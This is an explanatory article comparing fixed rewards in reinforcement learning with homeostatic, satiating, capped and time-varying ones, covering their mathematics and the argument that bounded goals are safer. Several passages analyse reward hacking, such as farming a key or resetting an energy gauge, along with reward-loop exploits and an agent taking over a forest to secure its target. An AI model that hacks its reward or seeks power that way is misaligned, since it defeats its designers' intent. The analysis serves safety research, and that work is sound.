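# Homeostatic, satiating and time-varying rewards for learning agents, compared with fixed rewards

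## Fixed rewards, the alternatives, and three ways to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, its reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Designers usually choose one rule for computing the reward and keep it fixed, so a point is worth the same whether the agent has collected none before or ten thousand. By contrast, a food pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a sated one, as Keramati and Gutkin observed in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and an overfed animal may refuse food altogether. Homeostatic, satiating and time-varying rewards apply this idea to artificial agents by making an outcome's value depend on how much the agent already has or on when the outcome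 occurs. Whether this improves the agent depends largely on how improvement is defined.

### How a reward shapes behaviour

An agent might, for example, gather food in a small simulated forest. At each step it is in some state, which includes where it stands, what it sees and perhaps how full it is. It picks an action, such as walking north or eating a berry, then receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor.

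The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Adding up everything the agent will receive, discounted in this way, gives the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a berry worth 1 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, so the discount factor is already part of the agent's objective, even though people don't usually think of it as a goal.

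An agent cannot observe its future return, so most methods have it learn an estimate, called the value of a state. After each step, the algorithm moves the previous state's estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and γ times the estimated value of the next state. Value therefore spreads backwards from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. If berries grow by a stream, the agent learns to value the stream highly even when no berry is in view, and it can end up seeking places and signs that give no reward themselves.

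Policy-gradient methods use these estimates to adjust the policy directly. After the agent acts for a while, the algorithm computes an advantage for each action, meaning how much better or worse things went than the value estimate predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so, in proportion to its size. Running several updates on the same batch of experience saves data, but it can cause harmfully large changes to the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to limit these changes. PPO takes the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO with that band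 averaged 0.82. Without any limit on policy changes, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of a very poor result on one task.

Many implementations of PPO normalise advantages within each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Advantages of 20, 10 and −30 become roughly 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Advantages of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03 become the same numbers, so the policy changes just as much when the advantages are tiny as when they are large. Normalisation can also flip signs. Advantages of 1, 2 and 6 become roughly −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, so the algorithm discourages two actions that went better than expected.

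How much this matters is unsettled. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes both effects in the training of language models. As the policy approached the best achievable one, normalisation stretched the small remaining advantages over a large and growing range. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved results on held-out problems. *Magistral* (2025), also on language models, compared normalising over a minibatch, normalising over the answers to a single prompt, and not normalising, and found no significant difference. Rewards that shrink with satisfaction give more reason for concern than most, because an agent that is nearly satisfied has only small rewards left to learn from.

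### One forager under five reward designs

A fixed scalar reward is a single number given at each step, computed by a rule that ignores how much the agent has already received. For example, an agent that gathers food gets 1 for every meal, no matter how many it has already had.

A homeostatic reward starts from a set point, the value at which some internal quantity, here energy, is meant to stay. The drive is a number that measures how far the internal quantities are from their set points. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, require that it be lowest at the set point and rise with distance from it in either direction. Squared distance will do for a single quantity. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

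reward = drive before − drive after

Eating lowers the drive of a hungry agent and pays. The same food raises the drive of an overfed agent and costs it something.

A satiating reward shrinks as the agent gets more of the rewarded thing, and may recover after a period without it. A capped reward has an upper limit, either on its total or on its value for a single answer. A time-varying drive changes in strength, so the same meal is worth different amounts at different times.

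In this numerical example, the agent starts with energy 0 and has a set point of 5. Each meal adds 1, and the meals follow so closely that the agent burns no energy between them. The rules below are only illustrations, scaled so that the first meal gives a reward of 1 under each rule.

| Reward design | Rule in this example | 1st meal | 3rd meal | 10th meal | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalar | 1 per meal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
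| Homeostatic | Fall in squared distance from the set point, divided by 9 | 1 | 0.56 | −1 | 0 |
| Satiating | 1 divided by the number of the meal | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.93 |
| Capped | 1 per meal up to a total of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Time-varying drive | Homeostatic payment times a weight: 1 for meals 1–2, 2 for meals 3–5, 0.5 afterwards | 1 | 1.11 | −0.50 | 2.39 |

Eating can be a mistake only in the rows with a set point. The capped agent has no reason to eat or refuse a sixth meal. In the homeostatic row, the reward for each meal shrinks gradually because the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the drive were the plain distance, the first five meals would each give the same reward, and the sixth would give a penalty of the same size.

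A satiating reward does not necessarily have a cap on its total. Under the satiating rule in the table, the total has no ceiling but grows slowly, and the agent would need more than twelve thousand meals to reach 10. If each meal instead gave half as much reward as the one before, the total could never exceed 2. A homeostatic reward does have a ceiling, because total relief minus renewed need cannot exceed the drive the agent started with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) centres on this fact.

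Metoyer's own reward combines homeostatic and satiating designs. Three needs (to see new views, to pick things up, and to open doors) grow by a fixed amount per step. The drive is the sum of their squares, and the agent earns reward by relieving them. Each need stops at zero, which is also its set point, so surplus relief brings neither reward nor penalty. The reward is therefore homeostatic while a need is above its set point but only satiating once the need is met, which makes results obtained with it limited evidence about agents that are penalized for excess.

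Drives can vary over time in several ways. Moerland and colleagues describe a 2006 system by Konidaris and Barto that gave each drive a changeable weight, so that a resource that was hard to find could take priority earlier. The weights in the table imitate a spell of scarcity around the third meal, so that meal earns more reward than the first even though the agent is less hungry. The internal state can also drift. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) objected to the original homeostatic model because an agent whose energy never falls by itself can reach its set point once and then sit still indefinitely. Their agent's internal state changes even when it does nothing. Yoshida and colleagues add that the set point itself may move.

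Changing weights also let the agent gain reward without ending any closer to its set point. In the homeostatic row, the rewards from the ten meals cancel out because the agent ends as far above its set point as it began below it. With weights, the same meals give a net reward of 2.39, because three of the five useful meals earned double the reward while all five harmful ones brought only half the penalty. A designer can subtract the jump in drive from the agent's reward whenever a weight goes up, and add the drop in drive when a weight goes down. That reduces the net reward here to 1.39, but the agent then gains and loses reward through events it did not cause.

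Formally, all of these rewards still come from a fixed rule, but they differ in the information that enters it. A homeostatic reward looks erratic to an agent that sees only the forest, because the same berry in the same clearing gives a reward of 1 in the morning and −1 at night. Keramati and Gutkin therefore proposed adding the internal state to what the agent observes, which turns the homeostatic reward back into an ordinary function of the state. They also noted that the number of states multiplies with every internal variable. Three needs with ten levels each make a thousand versions of every place in the forest, and an agent that learned about each version separately would make little progress. Neural networks reduce this problem by generalising across similar states, but they may generalise wrongly.

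### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives, and that food rewards a hungry animal because it reduces one. Laurencon and colleagues point out that his theory had trouble with animals that eat or drink before any shortage appears, since a present deficit cannot explain behaviour that anticipates a future one. Engineers still built agents with drives. Moerland and colleagues trace early agents with internal needs to Cañamero in 1997, and an early version that used reinforcement learning to Gadanho and Hallam in 1998. The 1998 agent's hunger rose when it lacked resources, its pain when it collided with things, its restlessness when it failed to make progress, and its temperature when it used its motors heavily. Keramati and Gutkin combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning in 2011. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for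 integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), they developed it further and proved that an agent which discounts the future serves its bodily stability by maximising reward for reducing drives. Because a reinforcement learning agent takes future rewards into account, their version could also explain anticipation. Safety researchers took up the subject later, for a different reason. Metoyer cites Pihlakas and Pyykkö, who built simple test environments around homeostatic and bounded objectives, for the view that such objectives weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

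### Three standards of comparison

**Goal generalisation** concerns what the agent pursues outside the conditions it trained in. Suppose every edible berry in the training forest is red. The designer correctly rewards only eating, but the agent may learn to seek red things because food in that forest is always red. In a yard full of red pebbles, it would then collect pebbles and starve. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct.

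A homeostatic reward would not obviously prevent this. The berries would still be red, so the agent would probably learn to head for red things when hungry. Internal states also add new conditions under which the agent can generalise badly. Keramati and Gutkin, reviewing experiments on animals, note that habits keep the values learned under the old motivational state and cannot adjust to a new one without further learning. Something similar could happen to an artificial agent that was hungry throughout its training and then has too much food for the first time.

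**Resistance to reward hacking** concerns flaws in the reward itself. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. We can distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation by continuing to score the agent with the training reward. An agent that hacks its reward scores highly, while the pebble collector scores nothing because its reward was sound but its learned goal was wrong. A better reward can stop the hacking without changing the pebble collector's behaviour, so we can learn little about one failure from evidence about the other.

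Hacking comes in two forms with different remedies. Farming means repeating a rewarded event for its own sake. If the agent is rewarded for picking up berries, it can drop one berry and pick it up again all day; Metoyer checked whether agents did this with a key. Wireheading means interfering with the agent's own reward signal or with the quantities it is computed from. The forager would do it by setting its energy gauge to full without eating. Metoyer gave agents an action of this kind, which resets all their needs to zero without changing the reward formula. Satiation directly discourages farming because it makes the next identical event earn less reward. It doesn't protect the gauge from tampering, because a false reading of "full" earns as much reward as a real meal and usually takes less effort.

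**Stability** covers both the learning and the behaviour that results. Learning is stable if training runs from different random starting points reach similar competence, and if small changes in the setup, such as switching off advantage normalisation, do not change the outcome much. Behaviour is stable if the trained agent keeps its energy near the set point instead of alternating between gorging and fasting. An agent can learn that alternating pattern smoothly, so successful training is not evidence of stable behaviour. A fair test also has to measure the energy itself, because if an agent has learned to reset its own energy gauge, the gauge will show perfect balance while the agent starves.

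## The mathematics of rewarding a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under certain conditions, rewarding an agent for a fall in drive makes collecting reward equivalent to keeping its internal quantities near their set points. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, and the same algebra shows why the agent's total reward has a ceiling. Small changes to the formula can remove that ceiling.

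### The drive function

Suppose an agent has to regulate several internal quantities, such as energy, water and temperature. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be their current levels, and h₁*, h₂* and so on their set points. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The designer chooses the constants n and m. Setting both to 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point, while n = 2 and m = 1 gives the squared distance. The reward, as before, is the fall in drive:

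r = D(now) − D(next)

Researchers still use this definition, sometimes with a constant factor in front, as in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

The constants n and m affect what the agent prefers. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 in their 2014 paper. With a single need, n > m means that each further unit of deficit adds more drive than the one before, so a hungrier agent gains more from the same meal. The agent also prefers a certain meal to a gamble with the same average size. For example, if drive is the squared distance from the set point, an agent 6 units short gets a reward of 27 from a certain meal of 3 units, but only 18 on average from a coin flip between nothing and 6 units.

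When m > 1, a deficit in one need reduces the reward for satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is again the squared distance, so an agent with a food deficit of 3 and no other need earns 9 by eating its fill. If it also has a water deficit of 4, the same food earns it only about 2.4. With n = 2 and m = 1, the food would earn it 9 whatever its water deficit. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) print the constants in the opposite order, m > n, but then a hungrier agent would gain less from the same meal, so the later condition is almost certainly the intended one.

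Most of what follows needs only one quantity, with drive defined as its squared distance from the set point. If the set point for energy is 10 and the current level is 4, the drive is 36. Three meals of 3 units each raise the level to 7, 10 and then 13, which changes the drive to 9, 0 and then 9. Since the reward is the fall in drive, the agent earns 27 for the first meal and 9 for the second, and loses 9 for the third.

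### Why more reward means less deviation

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The agent's discounted return is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the pairs gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

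D₀ is the drive before the agent acts, so no policy can change it. If γ is below 1, the factor (1 − γ) is positive, so maximizing the return minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. This is Keramati and Gutkin's theorem. The identity holds for every sequence of events, so it also holds on average when the environment is random.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing discounted reward is equivalent to minimizing discounted drive for paths that end at the set point. If the agent stops after w steps with drive D_w left over, the formula gains an extra term, −γʷD_w, and the best path can differ between the two objectives. For an agent that never stops, this term shrinks to zero if the drive is bounded. Laurencon and colleagues use this in their continuous-time version, where the internal quantities are bounded and the agent has no final state to reach. They find that the return equals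 the current drive plus ln(γ) times the total discounted future drive. The logarithm is negative, and at γ = 0.99 it is about −0.01, nearly the same as −(1 − γ). Their discount factor applies to elapsed time, whereas the original applies to each action, however long it takes.

An agent can sometimes reduce the discounted sum of its drive by accepting a higher drive for a while. Suppose an agent at its set point of 10 can tell that it will lose 6 units of energy on the step after next, and that it can return to the set point straight afterwards. If it does nothing, its drive is 0 and then 36. If it eats 3 units in advance, its level goes to 13 and then 7, so its drive is 9 both times. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 32.4 if it does nothing and 17.1 if it eats early, so the agent does better by eating early even though this first raises its drive from 0 to 9. This is the anticipatory eating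 that Hull's theory could not explain. A less patient agent, with γ below one third, would do better to wait for the loss.

### Why the theorem needs discounting

With γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero, so only the drives at the start and the end remain in the formula.

The agent at level 4 can eat two meals immediately, or wait one step and then eat them. With γ = 0.9, its return is 35.1 if it eats immediately and about 31.6 if it waits. With γ = 1, its return is 36 either way. It would still be 36 if the agent waited a thousand steps or overate to level 100 on the way, provided it finished at level 10.

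Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk between two points on a hill, where going down is rewarded and going up is penalized. If the walker weighs every minute equally, descents and climbs offset each other, so the total reward depends only on the heights of the two endpoints. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes down immediately and stays in the valley for as long as possible.

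Keramati and Gutkin also ran simulations in which the missing preference did little damage. An agent that could raise or lower a single internal quantity by one unit per trial started 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than 40 units from it over a million trials. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. They report that agents also stayed within bounds with γ = 0 and γ = 1. An untrained agent wanders at random, usually turns back before it has gone far, and by then has learned that the outward steps were penalized. The way an agent learns can therefore keep it near the set point even when its objective doesn't favor staying there. In this simulation, though, the level changed only when the agent changed it, and only by one unit at a time. An agent whose energy falls by itself, or that can do itself serious harm in one step,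 has less opportunity to learn gradually.

### A ceiling on the return

The formula for the return starts with D₀ and subtracts a sum of drives, none of which can be negative. The return can therefore never exceed the starting drive. Without discounting this is easy to see, because the intermediate drives cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{N−1} − D_N) = D₀ − D_N

This is a telescoping sum. In the example with three meals, the rewards add up to 27 + 9 − 9 = 27, which is the starting drive of 36 minus the final drive of 9. The agent could have earned 36, the most possible under any policy, by stopping after two meals.

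The same limit applies at every later moment, so an agent that has reached its set point can expect a future return of at most zero. If its energy keeps falling, it will earn reward for thousands of meals, but it will lose the same amounts as its hunger returns between them, so it gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to be fed.

The ceiling limits the agent's gains but not its losses. If the agent at level 10 runs down to 0, it loses 100, so it can have strong reasons to protect its food supply even though it has nothing left to gain. The ceiling also doesn't protect the energy gauge from tampering, since resetting it to 10 in a single step earns the entire starting drive at once, which no other policy can beat. Metoyer tested whether the limited size of that reward makes tampering less attractive in practice.

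Under this formula, an agent that can end its episode without penalty does best to quit once it is sated. Its energy will fall again, so it can only lose reward by carrying on, and the zero return from quitting is the best available. A hungry agent would eat first and then quit. The original theory avoids this problem by assuming that nothing follows arrival at the set point. This assumption is one of the objections that *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) raises against the theory. A designer who wants an agent to stay in operation needs either to add a separate penalty for ending the episode or to treat the end as a permanent state of high drive.

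### Rewarding relief without charging for renewed need

It may seem unfair to penalise an agent for getting hungry, since it cannot help using energy. A designer might therefore reward every fall in drive and ignore every rise:

r = D(now) − D(next) if the drive falls, and 0 otherwise

With this change the rewards no longer cancel. Suppose the agent starts at its set point of 10, lets its energy fall to 7, eats 3 units, and repeats the cycle. In each cycle, the full homeostatic reward gives it −9 and then +9, while the relief-only reward gives it only the +9, so the relief-only total grows without limit. Discounting keeps the return finite but doesn't restore the ceiling. If each cycle takes two steps, the return is about 43 with γ = 0.9 and about 448 with γ = 0.99, although the starting drive was zero.

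Measuring drive as squared distance makes the problem worse, because relieving deep hunger then earns disproportionately more reward. Suppose energy falls by 1 per step and a single meal can restore all of it. An agent that eats after one step of fasting earns a reward of 1 every two steps, an average of 0.5 per step. After three steps of fasting it earns 9 every four steps, or 2.25 per step, and after six it earns 36 every seven steps, or about 5.1 per step. The agent therefore earns the most by fasting for as long as it can survive, eating a full meal, and repeating the cycle. Subtracting half of each rise in drive from the reward would only halve the total for each cycle.

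Something very similar happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 description. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Half of each circle brought it closer to the goal and earned reward, while the other half took it away without penalty, so it could approach again. Distance from the goal plays the same role here as drive does for the forager. In both cases, the remedy is to make the agent lose as much reward on the way out as it gains on the way back.

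### The link to reward shaping

Extra rewards for progress, like those in the bicycle experiment, are known as reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add them without changing which policies are optimal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their method. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ, and adds to the reward for each step

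F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

An agent that moves in a loop returns to the potential it started from, so it gains nothing overall from the extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

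The homeostatic reward is almost an example of potential-based shaping. Yoshida and colleagues mention the connection, and the exact relationship follows from the definitions. As a derivation, let the potential be the negative of the drive, so that Φ = −D. The shaping term is then D(now) − γD(next), and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

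The part in square brackets is pure shaping, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The remaining term is a penalty at each step, equal to (1 − γ) times the next drive. A homeostatic reward therefore has the same optimal policies as a fixed reward that penalises the agent for being away from its set point. Any difference in goals between agents trained with the two rewards would have to come from how they learned. With γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and only the shaping is left, which also shows why the theorem needs discounting.

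The size of the fine matters when the agent also has a job to do. Suppose it can earn a reward of 1 per step by collecting coins, but only if it lets its energy drop from 10 to 4 and stay there. The drop gives it a one-time reward of −36. With γ = 0.99, an endless supply of coins is worth 100, so the agent lets its energy drop. With γ = 0.9, the coins are worth only 10, so it keeps its energy at 10. A designer who changes the discount factor for a technical reason, such as speeding up training, therefore also changes how much weight the agent gives to its energy. Dividing the homeostatic reward by (1 − γ) prevents this, because the fine per step then equals the drive whatever the discount factor. It also multiplies the ceiling on the return by 1/(1 − γ), from 36 to 3,600 when γ = 0.99.

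The shaping part doesn't affect the optimum, but it can affect how quickly the agent reaches it. Wiewiora studied Q-learning, a method in which the agent stores an estimate of its future return for every action in every state. He proved that adding a shaping reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates instead. Rewarding falls in drive is therefore equivalent to penalizing the agent for its drive and starting it with higher estimates for states with low drive. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several definitions of reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* and found that agents learned best with the difference in drive, which fits this account. However, Wiewiora's proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table, and a designer can't set a neural network's initial estimates one by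 one. He also warned that a badly chosen potential can slow learning. Drive could be a poor choice where the agent must go hungry for a long time before it reaches food.

### Changing drives and hidden states

Adding the internal levels to the state makes a homeostatic reward a fixed rule again, and a time-varying drive needs only a little more. Let the enlarged state be

x = (surroundings, internal levels, current weights and set points)

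The reward for moving from one enlarged state to the next is then an ordinary function of those two states. If the next enlarged state depends only on the present one and the agent's action, perhaps with some randomness, the standard theory of reinforcement learning applies unchanged. When the weights follow a timetable, it is enough to include the time in the state.

Changing weights can also remove the ceiling on total reward. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from a set point of 10, times a weight that alternates between 0.5 and 2. An agent that fasts from 10 to 7 while the weight is 0.5 loses 4.5 in reward, and if it eats back to 10 once the weight is 2, it gains 18. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely, gaining 13.5 each time. Subtracting the jump in drive from the reward when the weight rises exactly cancels this gain. The agent doesn't cause the weight to rise, but it can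 avoid the penalty by being full at that moment, which gives it a reason to eat before a period of scarcity.

The agent need not learn all the extra states separately. Keramati and Gutkin note that the enlarged problem contains much redundancy, since where the agent can walk doesn't depend on how hungry it is. A neural network designed around this could learn the layout of the forest once and use it at every level of hunger.

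An agent that can't observe its internal levels has a more basic problem. Suppose it sees only the food in front of it, and its energy is 4, 7 or 10 equally often. A meal of 3 units then earns it 27, 9 or −9, an average of 9, so it learns to eat every time, even when it is full. This keeps it overfed, so every meal now earns a negative reward. The learned value of eating falls until the agent stops, hunger returns, and eating becomes rewarding again. Training can keep swinging between always eating and never eating, neither of which is right.

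The agent needs to know the direction of its deviation from the set point as well as the size, and the drive gives only the size. The drive is 9 at both level 7 and level 13, but a meal earns a reward of 9 at level 7 and −27 at level 13. Laurencon and colleagues therefore let their agent observe the signed difference between each level and its set point. The agent doesn't need to know the set point itself.

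Memory can sometimes make up for a missing observation. For example, an agent that remembers its last few meals can estimate how full it is. Yoshida (2025) suggests that memory could also help agents that do observe their internal levels. The reward depends only on the sequence of those levels, so an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could use them to infer the rewards for its recent actions and adapt without further training.

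Keramati and Gutkin propose a rough correction for an agent that learned its values in one internal state and is now in another. It multiplies every learned value by the new drive divided by the old one. They prove that this can be exact only if all the deviations grow or shrink by the same factor. If an agent trained while hungry and is now full but very thirsty, the correction would make it search harder for food.

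### Corrections that arrive late

The theorem identifies the best policy, but an agent with an imperfect policy can still fail to settle at its set point. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, offers a simple way to study this. Suppose that at each step the agent corrects a fraction k of the gap between its energy and the set point. It eats when it is below the set point and burns energy off when it is above. If e is the gap, then

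e(next) = e(now) − k·e(now) = (1 − k)·e(now)

The gap shrinks when (1 − k) is between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0 and 2. If k is between 0 and 1, the agent approaches the set point from one side. If k is between 1 and 2, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. If k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

Now suppose that each correction takes effect one step late:

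e(next) = e(now) − k·e(one step ago)

If the gap is multiplied by the same number λ at every step, then λ² − λ + k = 0. The gap dies away only if both roots of this equation are smaller than 1 in size, which happens only for k between 0 and 1. One step of delay therefore halves the range of safe corrections. With two steps of delay, the upper limit drops to about 0.62.

The table shows the energy level over the first six steps for an agent with a set point of 10 that starts at 4. In the delayed cases, the level was also 4 on the step before.

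| Strength k | Correction at once | Correction one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 7, 8.5, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8 | 4, 7, 10, 11.5, 11.5, 10.8 |
| 1 | 4, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4, 10, 16, 16, 10, 4 |
| 1.5 | 4, 13, 8.5, 10.8, 9.6, 10.2 | 4, 13, 22, 17.5, −0.5, −11.8 |

A correction of strength 1 works perfectly without delay, but a one-step delay makes the agent swing between 4 and 16 forever. At strength 1.5 with the same delay, the swings keep growing, and a real agent would soon starve.

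Eating involves this kind of delay because food takes time to reach the blood. An agent that eats until its blood sugar is right has already eaten too much by the time it stops. The delay also makes learning harder, because a reward that arrives long after a meal is difficult to connect with it. Keramati and Gutkin address the learning problem by supposing that taste and smell give an animal an immediate estimate of how the food will affect its body. Its reward is the fall in drive it expects from the food, and it receives this reward as it eats.

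An agent that is rewarded immediately for eating can still overeat if its internal level responds late. This doesn't happen in Keramati and Gutkin's equations, where the level changes as soon as the animal eats. With a delay, an agent at 4 expects to earn 27 from each of its first three meals, because its blood level is still 4. Enlarging the state again to include food eaten but not yet absorbed fixes this. The three meals then earn 27, 9 and −9 as before, and corrections based on the blood level plus the unabsorbed food behave as if there were no delay.

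Keramati and Gutkin point out that their theorem also requires the estimate to be correct on average. They give the example of saccharin, which tastes as if it contains energy but doesn't. If an agent at level 4 expects 3 units from each sip, it earns 27 for the first sip. Its energy doesn't change, so it earns 27 for every later sip too. This removes the ceiling, as the relief-only reward did. A designer can restore the ceiling by computing the drive from the agent's current estimate of its internal state and counting every correction of that estimate towards the reward. The agent then still gains 27 from the sip, but loses it when the energy fails to arrive.

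## The argument that bounded goals are safer, and the objections

A homeostatic reward limits how much an agent can gain, because the agent cannot relieve more drive than it started with. Several researchers have argued that this makes the agent safer, since it has a reason to stop once it has enough. They are partly right, but the limit applies to the agent's gains and not to the actions it will take.

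### Feedback that keeps an agent near familiar conditions

Beren Millidge, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, has argued for changeable rewards since 2022. He starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes hard for it. For a wild animal, eating is usually a good proxy for health. But if evolution had rewarded every meal equally, an animal with a large surplus of food would keep eating until it harmed itself. The feedback loop of hunger and fullness keeps the animal in the range where eating serves its health.

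Millidge proposes wrapping other rewards in the same kind of loop. The more an agent has achieved of one goal, the less reward it gets for pursuing that goal further, until another goal offers more. The designer then doesn't need to foresee everything that could go wrong at extreme values, as long as the loop keeps the agent away from them. He attributes the benefit to the negative feedback, not to the change in reward. This fits the earlier result that adding the internal state turns a homeostatic reward back into a fixed rule. He concedes that the loop needs tuning, because the penalty has to begin before the damage does. His example of poor tuning is human obesity, since calorie-rich food is newer than the feedback that regulates appetite.

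In a later essay, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge adds that an agent whose goal is to have enough should have less incentive to seek power, especially if the acceptable range is broad and fairly easy to reach.

However, the loop controls only the quantities it measures. A forager can hold its energy at 10 by picking berries each morning, or by fencing off the forest and driving out every other animal. Both methods keep its energy in the familiar range, but the second puts the forest in an unfamiliar state.

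### Several targets at once

Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, answers this partly by giving the agent many targets, some of which can concern its surroundings. He suggests a reward of this form, where the weights w express how much each goal matters:

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − level₁)² + w₂(target₂ − level₂)² + …]

This reward penalises the agent for its drive at every step instead of rewarding falls in drive. As the previous section showed, the two rewards lead to the same optimal policies if the agent has no other source of reward.

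Pihlakas expects two benefits from bounded goals. First, an agent with a target of 100 paperclips stops after making about 100, because making more would take it away from the target. Second, when an agent has several targets, extreme effort on one tends to push the others out of range. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, so a thirsty agent does better to look for water than to keep eating. He argues that safety goals should be bounded too, because an agent with an unlimited demand for safety might use all its resources to check that it was safe.

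He also lists difficulties. An agent that tried to keep hunger and thirst perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its day walking between food and water and get too little of both. Some needs also return. A person may have had enough novelty for today and want more tomorrow, so a goal that is limited at any one time can still be unlimited over a lifetime.

### A ceiling, a penalty for excess, and diminishing returns

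Arguments for bounded goals often conflate three properties that can occur separately. The table shows four possible rewards for an agent that has made n paperclips.

| Reward for n paperclips | Ceiling | Penalty for excess | Diminishing returns below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, up to a maximum of 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Minus the distance between n and 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Square root of n | No | No | Yes |
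| Minus the squared distance between n and 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As with the forager's meals, only a penalty for excess gives the agent a reason to stop at 100. Diminishing returns make it turn to other goals sooner. Pihlakas stresses the penalty, which he considers stricter than what researchers usually call mild optimisation. That term covers any design that makes an agent try less hard for the best possible result.

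Diminishing returns matter most when an agent has to divide its effort. A reward is concave if each further unit adds no more than the one before, as with the square root. Suppose an agent has 10 units to split between food and water. If its reward is the sum of the two amounts, every split gives 10, so it has no reason to avoid putting everything into food. If its reward is the sum of their square roots, putting everything into food gives √10 = 3.16, while an even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. Penalizing the squared distance from each target has a similar effect. Missing one target by 6 gives a penalty of 36, while missing two targets by 3 each gives a total of 18.

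The even split depends on both goals being equally easy to achieve. Suppose one unit of effort produces 100 units of food but only 1 of water. Under square roots, the best split of 10 units of effort is about 9.9 for food and 0.1 for water. Under logarithms, which flatten faster, it is 5 for each. The designer therefore has to choose the curve based on an estimate of how much effort each goal will take, and the estimate may be wrong. A set point for food is less sensitive to such errors, because the agent gains nothing from food beyond that point.

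Concavity also doesn't limit how much the agent wants in total. With square-root rewards, an even split of 1,000 units between food and water gives a reward of 44.7, ten times as much as an even split of 10. The agent would balance food and water but still try to acquire as much of both as it could. Pihlakas accepts that goals such as accumulating money may remain unbounded, and hopes that bounded goals alongside them will restrain them.

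### Guarding a target already met

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if its energy is in the target range at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. It can follow its usual route, which leaves it in range with probability 0.99, or it can take over every berry patch in the forest, which raises the probability to 0.999. Its expected reward equals this probability, so it takes over the forest. The surplus berries earn no extra reward, but they make the agent more likely to have enough. Spare stores, repeated measurements and defences against interference could also raise the probability of ending the day in range.

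Any penalty above 0.009 for the takeover would reverse the choice. With a penalty of 0.02, for example, the takeover's expected value drops to 0.979 and the usual route is better. This is an advantage of capped rewards, because no plan can beat the usual route by more than 0.01. If the agent instead earned 1 per berry and the takeover brought a million berries, the penalty would have to be close to a million. The same calculation explains why Millidge wants a target that is easy to reach. If the usual route already works with probability 0.9999, an extreme plan can add at most 0.0001.

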